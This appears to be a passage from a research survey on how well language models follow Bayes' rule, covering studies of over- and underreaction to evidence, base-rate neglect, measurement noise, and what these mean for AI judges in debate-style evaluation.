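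Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, treat a model as an information processing rule, something that takes in a prior and a likelihood and puts out a posterior. Their information processing gap is, in the words of Chen and colleagues, "the deviation from Bayes updates". The idea of such rules goes back to the economist Arnold Zellner, whose 1988 argument *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) re-examines. For a claim that is either true or false, Zellner's measure of lost information comes to

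q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where p is the posterior that Bayes' theorem gives and q is the one the rule produced. It is zero only when they are equal. In the example of the quotation, p is 56% and q is 45%, for a loss of 0.025 in natural logarithms. An answer of 67% would lose almost the same amount (0.024), so a measure of this type shows how far a model departed from its own numbers without showing whether it moved too little or too much.

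Chen and colleagues compared several ways for a model to update its beliefs on evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a heuristic the model had learned. The heuristic updates often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation on the tasks that used those beliefs.

Since exact calculation is optimal when its inputs are right, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world was wrong. Breaking the rule can then improve accuracy. Suppose the quotation would turn up 50% of the time if the claim were false, not 20% as the model stated. The true likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and the correct posterior is 34%. The model's incoherent answer of 45% is closer to that than the 56% calculated from its own numbers. So when c is measured against a model's own likelihoods, a value below 1 can reflect a partial correction for exaggerated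 likelihoods, and forcing a judge to compute its verdict from those likelihoods could make it less accurate.

### Recall, noise and rounding

Memorized answers can distort these estimates. According to *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* (Mandel, 2014), most psychological research on the subject since the 1970s has used a single type of problem, best known from an example about breast cancer in a woman from a group with a 1% base rate. A model whose training text includes such problems and their solutions could repeat the answer without weighing any evidence. Changing the numbers gives some protection. If 30% of the cabs in the cab problem are Green, the correct answer is 63%, and a model that still answers 41% is probably recalling the original.

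Noise can make a good reasoner look conservative. In an early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. The probability of rain, plus the probability of cold without rain, minus the probability of rain, cold or both, should be zero. For all four models, as for people, the results of such sums depended on how many terms were added and how many were subtracted. This would happen if every answer were pulled toward the middle, because the pulls cancel only when equal numbers of terms are added and subtracted.

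Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a model of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a person holds a coherent probability θ but can consult it only by drawing N samples, which they combine with a prior centred on 50%. The average answer is then

N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

where β is the strength of that prior (not the exponent β of Augenblick and colleagues). With N = 10 and β = 1, a belief of 90% comes out as 83% and one of 97% as 89%. In an urn problem with even priors, these answers would give a c of 0.73 and 0.61, even though the underlying beliefs were exactly right.

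Noise has a similar effect when the likelihoods come from the model. Random error in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a regression line. If the error's variance is a quarter of the variance of the true log likelihood ratios, a true slope of 1 appears as 0.8. Asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers reduces the problem, and the variation between answers shows how much incoherence is only noise. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. The sum of its answers to opposite questions differed from 1 by 0.064, about five times what the variation between identical requests would produce.

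Li, Wu and colleagues use a measure that corrects for a model's tendency to answer too close to 50%. After giving the model evidence about a coin, they show it 16 new tosses and estimate how strongly its answer depends on the old proportion of heads and on the new one. They divide the first slope by the second and multiply by 16 to get the number of new tosses that would carry as much weight as the old belief. If the model pulls all its answers toward 50%, both slopes shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

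An ideal reasoner gives 64 old tosses the same weight as 64 new ones, whether they are listed one by one or given as a count. Across nine open models, 64 old tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones when listed and 9 to 151 when given as a count. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the range was 58 to 67 in both formats. The weight a model gives evidence can depend heavily on how the evidence is presented, so an estimate of c from one format may not hold for another.

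Rounding matters because models give few distinct numbers. The 960 percentages that Qwen3.8-27B gave Li, He and Li took only eight values, and 70% of them were either 5% or 95%. On the log-odds scale, the distance from 95% to 99% is about as large as the effect of two red chips in Edwards's problem, so a model that often answers 95% will seem to ignore strong evidence. Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers must replace them with less extreme values, and their choice of values affects the results. When Li, He and Li moved their limit from 1% to 5%, the difference in incoherence between Jev and Qwen's first-token answers fell from 1.74 to 1.24 on the log-odds scale.

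### Do stated beliefs guide choices?

A model could state probabilities that follow Bayes' rule exactly and still not base its decisions on them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tested for this with four medical tasks. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, the same model saw the same patient and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The study covered 16 combinations of model and task, using GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout.

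If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about a patient, its diagnosis should not further help predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30% for two groups of patients but diagnoses the condition in only one of them. If that group turns out to be ill more often, the diagnosis reflects information that the stated probability left out. All 16 combinations failed this test. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15% on average for Llama, and by about 5% to 6% for the other three models.

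The other test checked whether choices shift consistently as the stated probability rises. They clearly did so in nine combinations. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, and only Llama on the fever task violated it. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the stated beliefs of the strongest models are imperfect but informative summaries of what drives their decisions. They add that passing both tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting.

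Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations to estimate what it knows. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read hidden facts about a game from these activations. The probes were consistently more accurate than the beliefs the models stated, and the models often failed to choose good moves based on either. But researchers have to train probes on the correct answers. Yamin and colleagues note that this brings in outside information, which makes it hard to say that a probe has found the model's own belief.

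### From probabilities to verdicts on arguments

An argument in a debate has no exact likelihood ratio, and none of these methods fully solves that problem. The probability of a speech, given that the claim is true or that it is false, depends on the debater's skill, what else the debater could have quoted and what the opponent has already said. Kim and colleagues remark that a true likelihood may not be well defined even for ordinary question answering.

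When the right answers are known, researchers can compare updates with outcomes instead. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) did this with biological hypotheses that experiments had already settled. Models read up to 16 related results, one at a time, and stated a probability after each. Among cases that started from similar beliefs, the researchers checked whether the actual odds that the hypothesis was true doubled when a model's odds doubled. If the actual odds rose by a factor of only 1.4, the slope would be 0.5 and the model would be overreacting. (For this slope, unlike for c, a value below 1 means updating too much.) The martingale score, used in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), requires neither likelihoods nor outcomes. It measures whether a model's current belief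 predicts the direction of its next update.

The same comparison with outcomes could work for debates on questions with known answers. The judge would have to give a probability before the debate and after each speech, as the human judges in Michael and colleagues' story debates did between rounds. The comparison would show whether speeches moved the judge too far on average, but not whether the cause was a neglected prior, a repeated point or a debater's selection of quotations.

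Asking a judge for probabilities may also change how it judges. Li, Wu and colleagues told models a coin's reported rate and then asked either for the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss. The correct answers are equivalent, but under one question no amount of new evidence changed the model's answer, and under the other the model gave the reported rate as much weight as 54 tosses. In *Beyond Calibration*, Qwen's first-token probability for a label differed by 0.13 on average depending on whether the question asked about that label alone or offered a choice among all three. A judge picking a winner is choosing among options, while most of the evidence on how models update comes from asking about one claim at a time.

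## Do models move too little or too much on new evidence?

Experiments have found both, sometimes in the same model. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, updated too little in the later rounds of a repeated game, but its updates in poker were three to six times too large. The results differ partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers measure "too much" in different ways. Several experiments also suggest that models distinguish poorly between strong and weak evidence. Nearly all the experiments asked models for probabilities, predictions or choices, rather than asking them to judge arguments.

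### Updates that are too small

Imran and colleagues tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, and found that every one updated too little. The slope of observed on expected updates corresponds to c and should be 1. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each family.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation of observed and expected updates | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
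|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 / 10.31 | 0.594 / 0.688 | 0.295 / 0.352 | 70% / 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 / 8.03 | 0.658 / 0.739 | 0.381 / 0.457 | 74% / 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 / 14.77 | 0.667 / 0.743 | 0.390 / 0.482 | 74% / 76% |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 / 1.61 | 0.477 / 0.595 | 0.351 / 0.329 | 64% / 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 / 12.00 | 0.505 / 0.681 | 0.340 / 0.396 | 64% / 74% |

A model with the highest slope here, 0.482, would answer 84% to Edwards's twelve-chip problem, where the correct answer is 97%. Even the largest model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

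Larger models followed the expected updates more closely. Across models, the coherence coefficient (the third column) correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. The slope also mostly rose with size. But no model had more than 15 billion parameters, and Imran and colleagues caution against extrapolating to larger models or to ones with further training.

They are unsure why the slopes are so low, but suspect the cause is their evidence texts, to which the models assigned far lower probabilities than to the class names. Random error in the expected updates would also flatten the slopes, but it can't fully explain them. If all the scatter came from such error, dividing each slope by the squared correlation would recover the true slope. For the larger model in each family, that gives 0.74 to 0.93, still below 1. Systematically exaggerated likelihoods could explain the remaining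 gap.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tests models in repeated two-action games where the exact likelihood ratios are known. The opponent is one of two types, and each type chooses between the actions with fixed probabilities. In 800 games, the researchers tracked the model's beliefs about the opponent's type by asking the model and by reading its internal activations with probes. In Llama 3.1 70B, the internal updates were about the right size at first but later became too small. Their correlation with the correct updates fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in a poker variant and a word game with a hidden player. Updates also shrank over time in the other two models, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models' stated beliefs were less coherent than their internal ones from the start.

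The opponent's move in round 12 is as informative, on average, as the one in round 2, so the strength of the evidence doesn't explain the decline. A prior weight d below 1 might. The change in a reasoner's log-odds is

c × (log likelihood ratio) − (1 − d) × (log prior odds)

and the second term grows as the reasoner becomes more confident. Suppose c is 1, d is 0.9, and a move should add 0.85 to the log-odds. Starting from 50%, the reasoner adds the full 0.85. Starting from 98%, where the log prior odds are 3.9, it adds only 0.46. Most moves favour the type that the model already suspects, so the measured slope would fall as the game went on, even though c never changed.

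### Forgetting earlier evidence

Coin-flip experiments by Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence that models discount older flips. The researchers showed models 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest. After each flip, they read the model's probability of heads on the next one. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts every past flip equally, matched the general shape of the answers but not their details. A version that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip matched better, where a γ of 1 is the same as ordinary updating.

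The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for the base Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version. After instruction training, γ also fell for Gemma-2-2B, from 0.49 to 0.31, but rose for Mistral-7B, from 0.69 to 0.91. With a factor of γ, all past flips together can never count for more than 1/(1 − γ) flips at full weight, which is about eight for the base Llama model and two for the instruction-trained one.

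A model with such a short memory reacts too much to the latest flip and too little to the series as a whole. After 50 flips of a coin whose bias stays fixed, the next flip should make up about 2% of the estimate. It would make up 12% with the base Llama model's γ and 53% with the instruction-trained version's. Some forgetting was sensible because the coin in the experiment did change, but two flips are too few to estimate any coin's bias.

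The models also did not completely overcome their initial bias toward heads when given evidence. Llama-3.1-8B's predictions moved much closer to the coin's true bias after three example flips, but still did not match it after 100.

### Updates that are too large

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) adapted the poker-chip experiments to conversations with language models. In their simplest task, they showed seven instruction-trained models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, one flip per turn. They asked for a prediction of the next flip and read the probability of "heads" from the answer token. The smaller models' probabilities often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often moved too far toward 0% or 100%.

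Some of the overshooting may come from training models to give correct answers, rather than from errors in estimating the coin's bias. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction for any single flip is heads. A model trained this way could therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads" even if it estimated the bias correctly.

The same models were too cautious on a different task. They read 50 movie ratings from one user, with the titles hidden, and estimated which of four types the user belonged to. The larger models gave the true type more and more probability, but always less than the Bayesian benchmark did. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the benchmark used each type's full distribution of ratings and the models saw only averages. On a third task, judging the urgency of medical symptoms, models again went to extremes, labelling between 54% and 95% of "urgent"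 cases as emergencies even when patients described their symptoms accurately.

The most extensive evidence of overreaction comes from *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. Five reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best protein variant, chemical reaction or material. In each of ten rounds, they chose a small batch of experiments, then saw the results. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option, such as a particular solvent, was to be in the best combination. The researchers also inferred the models' beliefs from the experiments they chose.

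No one can compute exact likelihood ratios for such a search, so the researchers used the martingale score, along with the comparison of belief movement and uncertainty that Augenblick and colleagues applied to markets. A model has overreacted if its high probability estimates tend to fall afterwards, and is entrenched if they tend to rise further.

Errors in measuring beliefs can make a perfect reasoner seem to overreact. If GPT-5-mini overestimates a belief in one round, its estimate tends to be lower in the next. In a simulation of a Bayesian agent whose beliefs were measured with noise, the usual calculation gave a martingale score of −0.035, where 0 is correct and negative values mean overreaction. The corrected calculation gave 0.002.

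With the correction, all five models still overreacted on all six datasets for which the researchers could estimate beliefs. They overreacted whether or not the prompt hid the chemistry behind the names of cars, animals and trees, so having relevant knowledge did not prevent it. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in later rounds. The researchers conclude that the models were not entrenched in this setting. The correction assumes that errors in successive readings are independent, which would be false if GPT-5-mini made the same mistake in every round. The estimated beliefs were also overconfident, and the researchers could not tell how much of the overconfidence came from GPT-5-mini.

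### Updates of nearly fixed size

In poker, an opponent's bets are evidence about the hidden cards. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player games and compared them with two benchmarks. One was based only on which cards were possible, and the other also took into account the opponent's actions.

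The model changed its beliefs three to six times as much as it should have in response to the opponent's actions. But the correlation between its updates and the correct ones was only about 0.06, so the updates contained almost no useful information. Its beliefs remained slightly closer to the benchmark that ignored the opponent's actions. It gave weak hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain conclude that the model's updates were nearly fixed in size, largely regardless of how strong the evidence was.

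### Do models overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong?

People overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Updates of fixed size would be an extreme case of this pattern, with β equal to 0 in the formula of Augenblick and colleagues. But their theory assumes that people know which way the evidence points, and a correlation of 0.06 suggests that Llama often did not know.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) provides a closer test. It gave 11 models, none using a reasoning mode, a forecasting task that Kremer and colleagues (2011) had given to people. Each model forecast the next day's demand for a product from past figures. In a stable market, a forecasting error is only noise, so the forecaster should ignore it. In an unstable one, most of the error reflects a lasting change, so the forecaster should adjust the next forecast by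 94% of the latest error.

| Forecaster | Stable market | Unstable market | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Llama 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

All 11 models overreacted in the stable market and underreacted in the unstable one, as people do. This alone is weak evidence of a shared bias, because the correct answers are so far apart that even careless guesses would tend to fall between them. How much a forecaster's reactions differ between the two markets shows more directly whether it took into account how informative the errors were. Llama's reactions differed about as much as people's, and those of the other three models in the table differed less. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also reacted much less than people overall, so they overreacted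 only mildly to noise but missed most of the lasting changes.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* cites *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that language models share the human pattern. However, the latter's most relevant experiment also involves forecasting. Models saw 40 values of a random series and predicted the next ones. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overreacted, treating changes as more lasting than they were. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the correct forecasts.

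Both experiments vary how long a change lasts, which is related to the strength of evidence but is not a likelihood ratio. A more direct test would be to give models the card problems of Augenblick and colleagues and check whether c falls as the evidence gets stronger.

Models may also mistake the amount of evidence for its strength. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between options with the same ratio of positive to negative statements, and most preferred the option with more positive statements. Kahneman and Tversky found almost the opposite in people, who neglected sample size.

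### Why the results point in opposite directions

The conflict comes partly from the use of different measures. A regression slope equals the correlation between observed and correct updates, multiplied by the ratio of the observed spread to the correct one. If Llama's updates in poker were three to six times as spread out as the correct ones, a correlation of 0.06 would give a slope of about 0.2 to 0.4. The poker updates would then count as too small on the measure Imran and colleagues used, but too large on one that looks at how far beliefs move.

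Neglecting the prior can also look like overreaction in tests of belief movement. If a reasoner with a d of 0.6 is 90% confident in something and then receives uninformative evidence, its confidence always falls to 79%. This kind of predictable reversal counts as overreaction in the biochemical experiments. The fall doesn't depend on c, which could be well below 1, so the overreaction found in those experiments is compatible with the base models' low slopes.

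Some models report probabilities too extreme to be a good test of how they update. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, the posteriors that GPT-4o and Claude reported agreed with those calculated from their own priors and likelihoods. But in another part of the study, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio makes the correct posterior 100% for any nonzero prior, so agreement in such cases reveals little about how a model would handle ordinary evidence.

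The tasks also differ, and the weight a model gives a piece of evidence can depend on what arrives with it. In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) had models play households and company heads who revise their economic expectations. When several signals arrived together, the models gave each one less weight. They also gave much more weight to signals about their own situation than to signals about the whole economy. Models may therefore update more in an experiment that presents one vivid result at a time than in one that presents a summary of many.

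The models are not comparable either. Imran and colleagues tested base models, the coin and poker experiments mostly used instruction-trained ones, and the biochemical experiments used models that reason at length before answering. Reasoning can let a model calculate an update explicitly, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* concludes that current models with suitable tools could already make complex belief updates in scientific work.

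The correct update is harder to determine when the evidence consists of arguments. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) instead compared models with people in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments, then had six models simulate each person. The models changed their positions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts, and failed to rank the comments by how convincing they were. These results show the models' predictions of how people respond to arguments, which may differ from how the models themselves respond.

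BayesBench also includes the task closest to judging. Samanta and colleagues used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. As each story unfolded, the model estimated the probability that the community had blamed the poster. It either read the facts in order or learned them in conversation with a simulated poster. Models gave lower probabilities in conversation, especially early on, when they had little relevant evidence. The larger models corrected much of this as the facts came in, while the smaller ones tended to keep favouring the poster. A judge in a consultancy is in a similar position, because it talks with only one side and that side chooses which facts to bring up first.

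## Do models neglect base rates?

The same model can use a base rate almost perfectly in one problem and nearly ignore it in another. GPT-4o gave the prior and the evidence about equal weight when a problem supplied numbers for both, but it hardly used a base rate stated a few lines earlier when the evidence was a description of a person. In most of the experiments, models estimated probabilities or chose between two containers of balls. In one, they also rated someone else's reasoning, which is closer to judging.

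### The bingo cages

*Who is More Bayesian* makes the most direct comparison with people. It gave three versions of ChatGPT the same problems that economists had given to students. The problems use two bingo cages. Cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and Cage B holds three of each. A ten-sided die decides which cage to use, with a rule that gives Cage A a prior of 30%, 40%, 60% or 70%. The experimenter draws six balls from the chosen cage, putting each one back before drawing the next, and shows the result. Participants know the rule but not the roll, and say which cage they think the balls came from.

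Suppose Cage A has a prior of 70% and three of the six balls drawn are N's. This sample is 0.70 times as likely with Cage A as with Cage B, so it slightly favours B. But the prior odds of 7 to 3 in favour of A outweigh this evidence, and the correct probability of Cage A is 62%. Someone who ignores the die, which sets the prior, would pick B.

*Who is More Bayesian* models the choices using the two weights c and d, a constant for any general tendency to choose one cage, and random error, which affects choices most when the cages seem equally likely. It also sorts participants into types with different weights, and finds three types among 79 students at the University of Wisconsin.

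| Share of students | Weight on the sample (c) | Weight on the prior (d) | d divided by c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.48 | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| 24% | 1.25 | 2.27 | 1.82 |
| 44% | 2.48 | 1.39 | 0.56 |

The ratios of the weights show that the largest group of students gave the prior too little weight relative to the sample, while about a quarter of the students did the opposite. Weights above 1 don't mean that the students overreacted, because we can estimate little beyond the ratio from their choices, and for the first type the standard errors are larger than the weights.

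A ratio of 0.56 did little harm here. If Cage A has a prior of 40% and four N's appear, these students would tend to pick A, although its correct probability is 48%. They would be right almost as often as if they had picked B. With a prior of 30% and the same sample, they would still correctly pick B.

In a second experiment, 22 students at the University of Virginia stated probabilities under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. For 45% of them, the weights on the prior and the sample were statistically indistinguishable from the correct value of 1 for each. The rest gave more weight to the prior than to the sample, so base-rate neglect was not the typical error in this group.

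*Who is More Bayesian* reports whether the ChatGPT versions gave more weight to the base rate or to the evidence, but not the weights themselves. Its main performance measure, efficiency, is the chance of picking the right cage divided by a perfect reasoner's chance. Small differences in efficiency matter because even guessing scores high. In an earlier experiment with the same cages, a perfect reasoner would have been right only about 70% of the time, so flipping a coin, which is right 50% of the time, would have had an efficiency of about 71%.

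| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency when choosing a cage | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Choices that match Bayes' theorem | 59.4% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| Heavier weight when choosing | Erratic | Prior | About equal | Varies by type |
| Efficiency when stating probabilities | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Heavier weight when stating probabilities | Erratic | Sample | About equal | Equal or prior |

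GPT-4 leaned toward the prior in one task and toward the sample in the other, so it had no fixed tendency to neglect base rates. GPT-3.5's answers were too erratic for the weights to describe them well. Stronger evidence for a cage sometimes made the model less likely to choose it.

The models also wrote out their reasoning, and another model, o3-mini, checked 500 responses from each for errors. GPT-3.5 ignored the prior in 82.4% of its responses, GPT-4 in 1.4% and GPT-4o in 0.6%. In a sample of 50 responses per model, a human grader found this error at the same rates as o3-mini did.

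Even so, GPT-3.5 picked the wrong cage in only 35.2% of those 500 responses. The sample and the prior often favour the same cage, and in those cases ignoring one doesn't change the verdict. GPT-4 usually had the right method. It miscalculated the probability in 72.0% of its responses but picked the wrong cage in only 14.2%. Correct verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a judge has used the base rate. Correct calculations didn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In one response, GPT-4o gave the probability of Cage A as 2,612,736/4,200,459 (about 62%) and then picked Cage B.

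Replacing the cages and balls in the story with ponds and fish made no clear difference to accuracy in 100 trials per version. But the new story still contained every number needed for the calculation.

### When the evidence is a description

Removing some of those numbers has a much larger effect. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) compared three kinds of problem. The first kind states everything needed to compute the answer. On 13 of 16 such problems, many adapted from classic studies of human error, the five strongest models they tested were right at least 93% of the time.

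The second kind gives the base rate but replaces the likelihoods with a description, as in Kahneman and Tversky's problem about Jack. The model is told that psychologists wrote descriptions of 100 professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, or the reverse. It then reads one description, of a man called Jason, and gives the probability that he is a computer scientist.

As with Jack, the unknown likelihood ratio cancels when we compare the two versions. The odds should be nine times as high when 75 of the professors are computer scientists. If they are r times as high instead, d = log r / log 9. The table shows d for the odds ratios that Li and Rui report. The figures for people come from the original experiment and later replications, which used groups of 70 and 30.

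| | Description typical of neither field | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

When the description was typical of one field, most of the models neglected the base rate more than people did. GPT-4o gave Jason a 78% chance of being a computer scientist when 75% of the professors were computer scientists, and a 74% chance when only 25% were. The models did better than people when the description fitted neither field, but in that case repeating the percentage from the prompt gives the right answer.

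Li and Rui conclude that the models can answer in two ways, by following Bayes' rule or by judging how closely the evidence resembles a typical case. GPT-4o could already do the Bayesian calculation, but it took a small change of wording to make it do so. When the prompt asked it to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, the 78% and 74% became 95% and 67%. Asking for a "posterior probability" had a similar effect. Across these wordings and the two typical descriptions, d rose to between 0.97 and 1.12.

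A general warning about bias may not have the same effect. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with prompts meant to reduce bias. The prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a set that mixed base-rate problems with others, such as sunk-cost problems. This figure doesn't show the effect on base-rate problems alone.

### When the model must recall the base rate

The third kind of problem gives no base rate. Li and Rui described a man called Adam who resembles a typical graduate student in agricultural and veterinary science, a much smaller field than business or computer science. They asked five models how likely he was to study each subject and how similar he was to its students, and asked separately for the base rates and likelihoods. The models' probabilities correlated strongly with similarity (0.90 to 0.98) and negatively with the base rates.

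When asked only about agricultural and veterinary science, GPT-4o estimated that 2% of graduate students were in the field. It estimated an 81% chance that the description would fit a student in that field and a 75% chance that it would fit a student in another. Given these estimates, the probability that Adam is in the field should stay at about 2%, but GPT-4o answered 44%. With a 2% base rate, that answer would be correct only if the description were almost 40 times as likely to fit a student in the field as a student in another.

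Some of the error may be in the likelihoods. Li and Rui wrote the description to be typical without being informative, but it seems unlikely to fit three quarters of all other students. The true likelihood ratio could therefore be well above GPT-4o's 1.08, though probably not close to 40.

Telling GPT-4o to use Bayes' rule helped much less here than it had with Jason. Li and Rui tried four prompts, each insisting on the rule more strongly than the last. Only the fourth led GPT-4o to calculate step by step, and the model then used the wrong base rate. Its calculations put the field's share between 10% and 30%, but when asked separately, it estimated 2% to 4%.

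Recalling the wrong base rate is different from neglecting a stated one, which gives a d below 1. A model with a d of exactly 1 can still give a badly wrong answer if it starts from the wrong base rate. Using 20% instead of 3% adds 2.1 to the log-odds, about as much as two or three surplus red chips in Edwards's problem. Li and Rui recommend putting base rates in the prompt, which would fix the recall problem, but the answers about Jason show that a model may then ignore the figure unless the prompt also makes it calculate.

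### Adding the prior back in

Another approach is to record the model's belief before it sees the evidence and combine the two afterwards. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, do this in a system that searches datasets for surprising findings. GPT-4o proposes a hypothesis and tests it by writing and running code. The system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. It does not take the second set of answers as the posterior, but pools both sets:

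combined belief = (1 + "true" answers before + "true" answers after) / (2 + all answers)

Suppose the model answers "true" 29 times out of 30 before seeing any results, and 15 times out of 30 after seeing results that are perfectly balanced. Balanced evidence should leave its belief unchanged, at about 94% by the same method of counting. The second set of answers alone would give 50%, which is complete neglect of the prior. Pooling the two sets gives 73%, which reverses about half of the drop from 94% to 50%.

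If the model has not neglected its prior, pooling counts the prior twice, and the combined belief moves too little. The method therefore corrects for base-rate neglect without measuring it, and is not an exact Bayesian benchmark.

Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o switched from believing a hypothesis was true to believing it was false more often than the reverse. It may have started with too little allowance in its priors for how often plausible hypotheses fail. However, the system was searching for such surprises, so these hypotheses are not a fair sample.

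### Judging someone else's use of a base rate

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* repeats experiments that Cao and colleagues (2019) ran on people. In the first problem, a man and a woman work at a hospital. One is a doctor and the other is a nurse, but the problem does not say which. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, with medians of about 73% and 67%. They revised their estimates after being told that either the man or the woman had performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery.

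The models' posteriors were roughly consistent with their own estimates, as people's had been, but those estimates made the base rate almost irrelevant. In 99% to 100% of trials, the models said that no nurses perform surgery, which means that whoever operated must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. Their answers about pilots and flight attendants were similarly absolute. People thought that some nurses might perform surgery, so the base rate still mattered for them.

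The second part of the experiment comes closer to judging. After the problem about pilots, the models read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about a "Person X" who says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 on every scale, and Claude's were 1. The researchers call the models' low ratings hypocritical, because the models had just used the same kind of base rate.

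The models' ratings are partly defensible given their own numbers. If no nurse performs surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong to call one more likely. This defence is weaker for a pilot study about other jobs, in which Person X said that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had. Many people who carve a pig are not butchers, so the base rate is relevant, but both models still rated the statement well below the midpoint. People were more lenient about these jobs than about doctors.

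The ratings suggest that a judge might penalise a sound statistical argument about a sensitive subject such as gender. They don't show that models reject base rates in general, because they reflect disapproval of sexism as well as accuracy.

### What a base rate is for a judge

For a judge, the base rate is how often claims or answers of a certain kind are right. Suppose a judge's checks pass 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the model in training gets 20% of such questions right, an answer that passes has a 43% chance of being right. A judge that ignored the base rate would estimate 75% and approve the answer. Once training has raised the success rate to 80%, an answer that passes has a 92% chance of being right. The base rate changes as the model learns, and a judge that sees one answer at a time can't detect the change unless someone supplies the new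 figure.

In a debate, the experimenter can assign the right answer to either debater at random, so that each has a 50% chance of having it. But the claims themselves also have base rates. If one debater argues that an experimental drug works and the other that it doesn't, the likelihood of each claim before hearing the arguments depends on how often drugs at that stage of testing turn out to work.

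A debate transcript seldom states that figure, because debaters have little space and tend to use it for the case at hand. The debater defending the less common answer has no reason to mention how uncommon it is. The opponent does, but the two can then disagree about whether to compare the case with all drugs, all cancer drugs or all drugs that act in the same way. For other questions, such as what a character in a story intended, nobody has measured a base rate. A judge will therefore usually have to recall or guess it, as the models did with Adam. Even if a debater states the base rate, the judge may give more weight to a vivid argument about the case, as the models did with Jason's description.

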